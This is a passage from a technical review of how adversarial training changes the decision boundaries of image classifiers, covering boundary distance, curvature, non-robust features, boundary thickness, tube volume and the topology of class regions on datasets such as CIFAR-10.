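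Adversarial training increased the boundary distance most along the high frequencies in all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies, so changing images in some directions moved the boundary mainly in others, much as a small change in the linear feature altered the network's use of the alternating one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hides some informative features from the network.

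A small number of images can have a similar effect locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions and continued training an ordinary network. The boundary moved much further from those 100 images along the original adversarial directions but changed far less around other images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

### Fragile features that predict the class

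If high-frequency detail helps to predict the class, a network that ignores it is discarding real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples result from information of this kind. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With the two classes written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the class on average:

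$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0.$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" relabels adversarial examples. The researchers slightly altered training images so that an ordinary network misclassified them, then labeled each image with the class the network had assigned. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. What the network had learned carried over to these photographs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats, rather than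 only exploiting flaws in the first network. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both could have learned the same patterns.

Suppose one feature takes the values ±1 and matches the class for 90% of images, while another takes the values ±0.01 and always matches the class. The Bayes classifier uses only the small feature and makes no errors. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can reverse the small feature but not the large one, so the best robust classifier uses only the large feature and is wrong on 10% of images. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary away from the Bayes classifier's and, if people can see only the large feature, towards theirs.

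Real datasets don't necessarily force this choice. In the example, the classes are closer together than the perturbation budget, but Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are farther apart than that. Small perturbations may easily reverse each fragile feature of an image, even though none of them turns it into a real example of another class.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, accepts that fragile features are useful for prediction and considers why people fail to recognise them. People may lack the visual acuity or be unable to grasp high-frequency patterns spread across a whole image. On this view, human categories are not automatically the better standard. However, the test photographs in the relabelling experiment came from the same dataset as the training images. A fragile pattern introduced by collecting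 or processing the photographs would therefore predict well in this test but fail on photographs from elsewhere.

Others object that non-robust features do not account for all adversarial examples. Richardson and Weiss describe an experiment by Nakkiran, who built a dataset without such features and found that convolutional networks trained on it were still vulnerable when the data were noisy. Richardson and Weiss's own symmetric datasets support the objection, because the networks learned fragile boundaries in all 15 cases even though the Bayes classifier, which has the best possible accuracy, is robust. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, had built a dataset to exclude non-robust features and found that ordinary training on it gave a robust network.

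These findings are compatible if adversarial examples have more than one cause. The relabelling experiment is good evidence that some perturbations contain real information about the class, but it cannot show that all of them do. The symmetric datasets show that training can also put the boundary too close to the data without any gain in accuracy. Moving the boundary away from the data brings it closer to the Bayes-optimal boundary only in this second case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

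## Distance and curvature of the boundary near real images

Nobody knows where the true boundary lies for photographs, so researchers can't check a network against it as they can with spheres or artificial faces. They can measure how far the network's boundary is from each image and how sharply it bends there, and compare the results for standard and adversarial training. These measurements describe the boundary's local shape but don't directly show whether it is in the right place.

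### Finding the distance

A minimal attack searches for the shortest change that alters the label. DeepFool, a common one, treats the network as linear around the current input. If the network gives the image label $i$, the shortest step to a tie with class $j$ in the linear version has length

$$\frac{|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_2}.$$

DeepFool makes a linear approximation of the network at the image and uses it to compute the smallest step to the boundary with each other class. It takes the shortest of these steps, recomputes the approximation at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the total change is its estimate of the image's distance from the boundary.

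The distance to the boundary that an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true distance. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after robust training, the true distance may have risen too, or the attack may have become worse at finding a boundary that hasn't moved. A lower bound requires a proof, such as the one randomized smoothing provides.

The bound can also be looser for one network than for another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network before and after a short period of adversarial training, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Accuracy against a single-step gradient attack rose from 38.0% to 61.0%, while accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. The single-step attack missed more than a third of the adversarial examples for the standard network but few of those for the robust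 one, so it showed a gain of only 23.0 percentage points, compared with 56.7 under PGD.

Hidden gradients cause the opposite error. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes no labels, so the boundary stays where it was. But for most correctly classified images, the softmax now gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the loss rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient then has no direction to move in, and the network looks robust. Researchers check for this by running the attack for more steps and by trying attacks that use no gradients.

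One can also fix a direction and search along it. A binary search starts with two points that have different labels, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Ten rounds shrink the interval about a thousandfold. Hidden gradients don't affect this search, since it uses only labels, but it may find a distant crossing if the label changes and changes back along the way. Testing points at regular steps avoids most of these mistakes but can miss a region thinner than one step. Both methods give an upper bound on the distance to the boundary in that direction, and searching in a random direction gives little information about the nearest boundary point.

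### Measuring how the boundary bends

The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set where $F = f_i - f_j$ equals zero. Its gradient $\nabla F$ is at right angles to the boundary. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, and let $t$ be a direction of length one that runs along the boundary. The curvature in that direction is, up to sign,

$$\kappa(t) = \frac{t^\top H\, t}{\|\nabla F\|_2}.$$

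This follows from differentiating $F$ twice along a path that stays on the boundary and has speed one. $F$ is zero along the whole path, so its second derivative along the path is also zero. This gives $t^\top H t + \nabla F \cdot a = 0$, where $a$ is the acceleration. The part of $a$ perpendicular to the boundary therefore has size $|t^\top H t| / \|\nabla F\|_2$, which at speed one is how sharply the path turns.

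We can check the formula on a circle of radius $r$. With $F = x^2 + y^2 - r^2$, the gradient has length $2r$ on the circle and $H$ is twice the identity matrix. So $t^\top H t = 2$ and the curvature is $2/(2r) = 1/r$, which is the known value for a circle. Multiplying $F$ by 10 doesn't change the curvature because the factor cancels, but swapping the two classes reverses its sign.

For images with $n$ colour values, the decision boundary has $n - 1$ dimensions, which is 3,071 for CIFAR-10. At each boundary point, the shape operator is a matrix that describes how the normal turns as one moves along the boundary. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, whose average is the mean curvature, and its eigenvectors are the principal directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that there is generally no reason for these directions to coincide at different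 points, so treating them as shared across images is an extra assumption.

The scores of a ReLU network are made of linear pieces, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere, and the formula gives a curvature of zero even if the boundary turns sharply where the pieces meet. Researchers therefore either compare gradients at two nearby points or use a smoother activation function.

A cross-section shows how the boundary bends. One picks two perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, classifies $x + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$ for many values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and colours each point by its label. A cross-section keeps all distances within its plane, whereas a projection can put distant points on top of each other. But the boundary near an image can look strongly curved, nearly flat or very far away depending on the directions chosen, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show in their review. A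 slice that doesn't contain the boundary's normal also exaggerates curvature. For example, cutting a sphere of radius 1 at a distance of 0.8 from its centre gives a circle of radius 0.6, with a curvature of 1.67 instead of 1.

### What a fair comparison needs

To attribute a difference between two boundaries to robust training, the rest of the comparison has to stay the same:

- The networks need the same architecture, including the activation function. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the curvature of the activation function itself affects robustness.
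- Both networks should classify every measured image correctly. For a misclassified image, the boundary distance is the distance out of a wrong region.
- The norm, the range of pixel values and the strength of the attack should be the same, and the norm used in training should be stated as well.
- Several networks of each kind, trained from different random seeds, are needed to separate the effect of the training method from chance.

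Curvature also depends on distance. If the nearest boundary point is at distance $d$ from an image, a ball of radius $d$ around the image contains no boundary inside it. At that point, the boundary therefore can't bend around the image more sharply than the ball does, so its curvature in that direction is at most $1/d$. This limit doesn't apply to bending away from the image. Moving the boundary from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the limit from 5 to 1.25, so some flattening can follow from distance alone. More generally, enlarging a boundary fourfold around an image would cut every curvature to a quarter without changing the boundary's shape. Multiplying curvature by distance would remove this effect.

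### Distances before and after adversarial training

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, compared networks with standard and PGD adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using $\ell_\infty$ training budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They then ran an attack that seeks the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation. The average perturbation was longer after adversarial training, rising from about 2.05 to 2.46 on MNIST and from 0.18 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10. These figures are converted from the paper's units to $\ell_2$ lengths with pixel values between 0 and 1.

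They also searched in random directions, 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 image, and tested points at regular steps. After adversarial training, the boundary in random directions was farther away on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST. If the boundary were a single flat surface that kept its orientation, its distance in every direction would change by the same factor. On MNIST, the nearest boundary moved away while the boundary in random directions came closer, so adversarial training must have changed the boundary's shape or orientation as well as its distance.

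In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance during training by running DeepFool on samples of 1,000 images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance was very small before training and jumped after the first epoch. Over the next 39 epochs of standard training it fell, quickly at first and then slowly. Test error was also falling during much of that period, so they doubt that overfitting explains why the boundary moved closer to the images.

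For adversarial training, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each batch with PGD examples. The average distance to the boundary then stayed fairly high, declining only slightly and later than in standard training. For a fully connected network on MNIST, it even rose slightly, and the average $\ell_2$ distance ended up nearly twice as large as after standard training. The $\ell_2$ distances grew even though the training attacks were limited in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Since the same architecture could keep its boundary away from the images, they doubt that the standard networks lacked the capacity to do so.

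Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and got closer during both kinds of training. The loss penalises misclassification, so training moves the boundary towards these images until it passes some of them, which are then classified correctly but still lie close to it. This explains part of the fall in average distance under standard training, but the correctly classified images as a whole also got closer to the boundary.

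Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images in their distance to the decision boundary. This may not hold for harder datasets, because Yang and colleagues found a large gap between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and on test images. Mickisch and colleagues mention CIFAR-10 in their abstract but left those results for a later version.

### From curved loss to flatter boundary

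In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of two conventionally trained networks' decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, meaning the boundaries were nearly flat in most directions, but they were strongly curved in a few.

The curved directions were partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions from 100 training images into a set of 200 shared directions. The boundary was also unusually curved along the leading directions in this set near images they had not used. The 200 directions make up 6.5% of the input space's dimensions. The part of an adversarial perturbation within them had 0.60 to 0.64 of the perturbation's total length, compared with 0.25 for random noise.

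Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then studied how adversarial training changes curvature. They further trained standard ResNet-18 networks on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Afterwards, in random cross-sections through the boundary's normal, the boundary was farther from the image and visibly flatter. They also measured the curvature of the loss by estimating the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives at 100 test images, and found that the large eigenvalues had shrunk sharply.

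A calculation shows how a curved loss can bring the boundary closer. Suppose the loss has to rise by $c$ before the label changes. Let $g$ be the length of its gradient and $\nu$ its largest second derivative in any direction. If the loss is well approximated by a quadratic function, the boundary distance is at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right),$$

and it equals this value if the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. With $c = g = 1$, a loss with no curvature puts the boundary at a distance of 1. A curvature of 4 brings it to 0.5, and a curvature of 12 to 0.33. The loss speeds up on the way to the boundary and so reaches the threshold sooner.

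This is only an estimate, because the quadratic approximation may fail. If $\nu$ is a proven limit on the curvature everywhere, the same formula gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes training that either rewards large certified distances for correctly classified images or directly lowers a bound on the curvature of the whole network. For layers that never stretch distances, that bound is the sum of the individual layers' bounds.

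Lower curvature might still be a side effect of adversarial training and not the reason it works. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the curvature without using adversarial examples. Their curvature penalty, CURE, is the squared change in the gradient of the loss over a short distance $h$:

$$L_r = \|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2.$$

The direction $z$ follows the signs of the gradient, because the loss tends to curve strongly there. After 20 epochs of further training with this penalty, the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

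| Network and test images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10, under PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Hidden gradients probably don't explain CURE's gain. Increasing the attack on the larger network from 20 to 100 steps lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. These results are good evidence that lowering the curvature of the loss can move the boundary away from the data. Adversarial training still did better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that it may affect more than the second derivatives of the loss, or that they could have tuned CURE better.

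However, the loss and the boundary can have different curvature. A linear classifier with two classes and $F = w \cdot x + b$ has a flat boundary, but its loss, $\log(1 + e^{-F})$, has the second-derivative matrix $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The loss is therefore curved only along $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely the direction of largest loss curvature lined up with the gradient, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised the value from 0.43 to 0.90. It would be 1 for the linear classifier, so the increase is consistent with the network becoming more linear. The high value after training also means that the largest remaining curvature runs mostly towards the boundary rather than along it, so its size is a poor measure of how much the boundary itself bends. Their direct evidence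 of a flatter boundary was a visual comparison of cross-sections.

A flat boundary can still be close to the data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note in their review that how easily an attack succeeds depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape. For example, the tilted line in the plane had no curvature and could still lie 0.1 from the data.

### Fifty directions around each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured both the distance to the boundary and its curvature, and looked beyond the nearest boundary point. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that every network in the study classified correctly. They mainly compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

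For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. Within the space spanned by the first few of these directions, they also drew 100 random directions and located the boundary along each by binary search. All of these distances are upper bounds.

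The table gives the percentage of the 100 images for which the boundary was farther away than a given $\ell_2$ length, along the first direction and along the tenth. (Paiton and colleagues report these results as accuracies. Dividing by each network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the percentages.)

| Length | Standard, first direction | Adversarial, first direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
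|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 95% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 88% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 0% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 19% |

The median distance was therefore between 0.1 and 0.25 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. These ranges contain the averages that He and colleagues found with other networks and another attack. Paiton and colleagues' text and measurements show that boundary distances rise after adversarial training, although their abstract describes them as falling. Even after adversarial training, 28% of the images had a boundary within the budget of 0.5.

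The standard network's boundary was close to the images in many directions. For 89 of the 100 images, even the tenth direction led to another class within a distance of 0.25. The distance grew smoothly from one direction to the next, by smaller and smaller amounts, and the boundary was usually not much farther away along random directions between the axes. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind sharp spikes in the boundary. Fifty directions, however, are less than 2% of the input space's 3,072 dimensions.

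Paiton and colleagues left out random directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of the directions for the standard network and 40% for the robust one. The missing boundary points are probably the more distant ones, so the boundary between the axes may be farther away on average than the remaining points suggest.

The search found 50 directions for every image in both networks, more than it could find for a linear classifier. With two classes, a linear classifier's shortest perturbation is at right angles to the flat boundary, and every later direction would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. With ten classes, the image's own class has at most nine flat boundaries with other classes, so the search could find at most nine directions. The boundary is therefore far from flat over this range, even in the robust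 network.

### How much flatter the robust boundary is

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained networks with ELU, a smoother activation function than ReLU, and computed the boundary's shape operator near 50 of the images. They compared boundary points between an image and its adversarial examples with boundary points between two test images. Under standard training, the boundary was more curved at the adversarial points. Adversarial training flattened the boundary at both kinds of point, with a larger effect close to the images.

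They then restricted the shape operator to smaller sets of directions. Curvature was greater along adversarial directions than along random ones, as Fawzi and colleagues' results would suggest. The difference in curvature between standard and adversarial training was also larger along these directions. Robust training therefore seems to flatten the boundary mainly in the directions where it was most curved.

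These measurements are the most direct evidence that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary near real images, as expected from the perimeter penalty in the theory. The boundary could still have a more complicated shape between groups of images, which is the possibility at issue in the dispute about complexity. It is also unclear how much of the flattening exceeds what a larger distance to the boundary would produce, because Paiton and colleagues compare curvature alone, not curvature multiplied by distance.

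Their controls are mostly good. The two networks share an architecture and activation function, and they are compared on the same images with the same norm. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave largely consistent curvatures, although for only ten images and eight directions each. The main weakness is that they trained only one CIFAR-10 network of each kind, reasoning that five seeds of each on MNIST had given similar distances. The difference in distance on CIFAR-10 is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain.

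Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, including one from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), which studied how curvature grows with depth in random networks. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions, where every principal curvature should be $1/r$. The 2016 formula had an average error of exactly $1/(nr)$ in every case, which is the error expected if it gives $n - 1$ correct curvatures and an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. So the formula appears to be right along the boundary once the extra zero is discarded. A later version that does not scale the gradient to length one had far larger errors than the 2016 formula on spheres of radius 1 and 10, but smaller errors at radius 0.1.

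The sign of the curvature is harder to compare across papers. Fawzi and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues both report that curvature near images tends to be negative after standard training. But Paiton and colleagues' derivation has a minus sign that Fawzi and colleagues' formula lacks, so "negative" may mean that the boundary bends in opposite directions in the two papers.

A flatter boundary does not necessarily match the true classes better. In the experiment with spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, the ideal boundary has a curvature of $1/1.15 \approx 0.87$ in every direction, so flattening it would be a mistake. The right amount of curvature for photographs is unknown.

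### Which classes lie nearby

The 50 directions also show which classes surround an image. Paiton and colleagues recorded the label reached along each direction and computed the entropy of these labels for each original class:

$$E = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of directions that lead to class $j$. The entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class, and highest if all nine other classes are equally common.

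| Original class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet-70-16, standard | WideResNet-70-16, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
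| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

For ResNet-50, entropy rises for eight classes and falls for birds and ships. For the larger network, it rises for six, and the average increase is 0.07, compared with 0.18 for ResNet-50. Cats have one of the largest increases in ResNet-50 but the largest decrease in the larger network. One seed per network is not enough to tell whether these differences come from the architecture or from chance.

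Paiton and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training the nearby classes are more varied and correspond less to similarity of meaning. The claim about variety is fair for ResNet-50, but the claim about similarity doesn't follow, because entropy measures only how varied the classes are. Suppose that every direction from a deer leads to trucks before robust training, and that afterwards the directions lead equally often to horses, dogs, cats and frogs. The entropy would rise from 0 to 1.39 (with natural logarithms), even though the neighbours would be much more like deer.

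The search method may also produce some of the extra variety. In a linear classifier, the shortest path to class $j$ follows the gradient of $f_j - f_i$. Any later direction is perpendicular to this path, so it doesn't change the gap between the two scores and can't lead to class $j$ again. The search would therefore find each class at most once, which gives the greatest variety possible for the number of directions found. Neither network's boundary is as flat as a linear classifier's, but flattening it could still raise the entropy, regardless of which classes resemble each other.

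Distance is another possible cause, since a search may meet more classes simply because it goes farther from the image. Fifty directions reach much farther in the robust network, where the perturbations become noticeable at about the twentieth direction, than in the standard network, where they become noticeable only after the fiftieth. Comparing the two networks up to the same distance would control for this.

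A test of whether the neighbours became less similar would choose a measure of similarity between classes beforehand, weight each neighbour by its share of the directions, and compare the averages before and after training. The paper's example images show a different kind of change. When the robust network classified an altered ship as a car, the perturbation had added shapes that looked like wheels. The path from ship to car passed through images with recognisable parts of a car, though the two classes may not be especially similar.

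## The overlap, topology and size of whole class regions

Two networks can have boundaries that are equally far from every test image and equally flat nearby, and still divide the rest of input space differently. Researchers compare whole class regions by classifying points on slices through input space, along line segments or at random locations. They have mostly used these methods to study architecture and regularisation, and rarely to compare networks before and after robust training.

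### Agreement on a plane through three images

Three images define a plane in input space unless they lie on one line. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) chose three random training images, laid a grid over the triangle they form and a little beyond it, and recorded the label a network gave each grid point. Every point inside the triangle is a weighted average of the three images. Planes far from the data were less useful because the regions there were large and smooth, with few features.

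Their reproducibility score is the share of grid points to which two networks give the same label, averaged over many planes. Suppose two networks classify a grid of 16 points. Each cell below gives the first network's label and then the second's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | cat, cat | cat, cat | dog, cat | dog, dog |
| Row 2 | cat, cat | cat, cat | dog, dog | dog, dog |
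| Row 3 | cat, cat | truck, truck | truck, dog | dog, dog |
| Row 4 | truck, truck | truck, truck | truck, truck | truck, truck |

The networks disagree at two of the 16 points, so the score is 14/16, or 87.5%. Somepalli and colleagues compare the score to "intersection over union", but that would be 14/18, or 78%, because the two grids share 14 pairs of point and label and contain 18 different pairs in total. In practice, they use 500 planes with 2,500 points each.

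Two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds agreed at 83.7% of the points, and two vision transformers at 75.1%. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar regions, and those of wider networks were more reproducible. Agreement between the ResNet-18 networks rose to 87.2% when Somepalli and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights. Adversarial training does the same for changes to the input, but their study doesn't show how it would affect agreement.

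Such a comparison would need separate agreement scores for two standard networks, two robust networks, and a standard network paired with a robust one. If the mixed pair agreed less than either matched pair, robust training would have moved the regions more than changing the seed does. The scores still wouldn't show whether the regions had moved towards the true ones. Most points on these planes are overlays of three photographs, which often have no correct label, and two networks can agree on a wrong label.

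### Boundary thickness

The decision boundary is a set of exact ties, so it has no thickness of its own. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, use the term for the width of a band beside the boundary where the network is not yet confident. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who measured the distances between classes.) Take an image $x_r$ with predicted label $i$, and let $x_s$ be the result of an attack that pushes the image towards a randomly chosen class $j$. Let $g_{ij}$ be the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$. The thickness is

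$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\right],$$

where $x(t)$ runs along the segment between the two points. In the main experiments $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so the integral picks out the part of the segment where class $i$ is ahead by less than 0.75.

For a linear classifier with two classes, a lead of 0.75 means probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125, which correspond to a score of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. The thickness is $1.95/\|w\|_2$, provided the segment is long enough to cross the whole band. Doubling the weights and the bias halves the thickness but does not move the boundary. Thickness therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as the boundary's position.

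Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. On CIFAR-10, Yang, Khanna and colleagues found thicker boundaries after mixup than after standard training. In supplementary material on the plane method, Somepalli (2022) shows that the decision regions of a ResNet-18 look almost the same with and without mixup. Mixup thus seems to widen the band of low confidence without moving the boundary much, at least on planes through training images. It also gives little protection against attacks. A mixup network had an accuracy of 96.0% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 2.0% under PGD at 8/255.

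Thickness was more informative among adversarially trained networks. Yang, Khanna and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, varying one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, weight penalty or stopping time. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test images. The average distance to the boundary along the attack direction did not separate the better networks from the worse ones. This is surprising because robust accuracy depends on distance to the boundary. It may mean that a single attack direction estimates that distance poorly.

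They compared standard and adversarial training directly only on images with artificially raised saturation, where the adversarially trained network had the thicker boundary. They also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, and found that a network trained on adversarial examples performed worse on ordinary photographs when the examples came from a network with a thicker boundary. However, none of the networks that produced these examples had been adversarially trained.

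### The volume of a thin tube

A boundary that twists and folds has a larger surface than a smooth one, but nobody can measure a surface in 3,072 dimensions directly. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, instead estimate the volume of a thin tube around it, which contains all inputs within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. For small $\epsilon$,

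$$\text{tube volume} \approx 2\epsilon \times \text{surface area}.$$

This is the first term of a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The later terms depend on curvature. The perimeter penalty of Bungert and colleagues also concerns a strip around the boundary, but it counts correctly classified data in the strip, while tube volume weights all of space equally.

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the volume by drawing random points in a chosen region, applying a single-step attack of size $\epsilon$ to each, and measuring the share whose label changes. In a unit square with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a share of 2% indicates a boundary about 1 unit long, and 4% indicates about 2 units. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of points drawn but not on the number of dimensions. An attack can miss the boundary, so the method tends to underestimate the volume.

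The sampling region matters as much as the tube. Sampling all of pixel space gave noisy results, so Burfitt and colleagues concentrated on two smaller regions. The first consists of boxes around training images. The second consists of boxes around boundary points, which they found by searching along the lines between pairs of training images from different classes.

They varied only dropout, from 0 to 0.5, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks, as dropout increased, the boundary volume near training images fell to a minimum at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the volume between classes generally rose. In their abstract, they describe boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy, but at best only the measurements near training images fit that description. In fully connected networks, the pattern depended on the dataset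 and the optimiser.

Burfitt and colleagues did not test adversarial training. If it lowered the volume near the training images, that result would mostly repeat what robust accuracy already shows. The volume between classes would be more informative, because it is relevant to whether robust boundaries take a more complicated route between groups of images. The attack would need multiple steps, because single-step attacks can miss more adversarial examples for a standard network than for a robust one.

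### Connected pieces and holes

Topology describes the features of a region that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces and the holes in them. A region is connected if every pair of its points is joined by a path inside it. Finding one path between two cat photographs along which the label stays "cat" shows that they lie in the same piece. Failing to find one doesn't show that they lie in separate pieces, because in thousands of dimensions there are always more paths to try.

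According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found decision regions that are connected but not convex. The straight line between two cat images can therefore leave the cat region even though some curved path between them stays inside it. Nguyen and colleagues (2018) argued that standard networks are not expressive enough to learn disconnected regions, and that this makes adversarial examples inevitable. Whether connected regions are correct depends on the classes. Gradual changes might link all photographs of cats, but a class that contains both aerial and ground-level photographs of airports could have separate pieces.

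A plane through images can make a connected class region look disconnected. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and varied the width of a ResNet-18. Near the width at which the network could only just fit the training set, the class regions on the planes they plotted broke into many small fragments, while much narrower and much wider networks had smoother regions. The fragments may still belong to one connected region, just as a flat cut through both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate pieces.

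Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2019) estimate topology from labelled data instead of from a trained network. They use a labelled Čech complex, which Burfitt and colleagues describe as a way to capture the shape of the zone between classes where the decision boundary lies. Methods of this kind place a ball around every data point, grow the balls, and record when separate groups merge and when holes open and close. Features that last over a wide range of radii probably belong to the underlying shape. The result can help researchers choose a model whose boundary is complicated enough for the data.

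The method works best with few dimensions. Burfitt and colleagues warn that pairwise distances become too similar in high dimensions, so that all the balls meet at about the same radius. Their own figure for CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for this, since it implies that the largest distance between two training images is about 11 times the smallest. These papers don't describe any comparison between standard and adversarial training, either for the connectivity results or for the data-based method.

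### How large a confident region is

Salvatore and colleagues made the most direct comparison of whole regions across networks with different robustness. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values. The perceptual manifold is a subset of the decision region that leaves out inputs near the boundary. To sample from it, they start with an image whose colour values are each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and use projected gradient ascent, a search much like PGD. The search follows the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$ and stops once the network's confidence in class $c$ exceeds 0.9. Only the valid pixel range limits how far the image can change.

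They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio, which uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal axes:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

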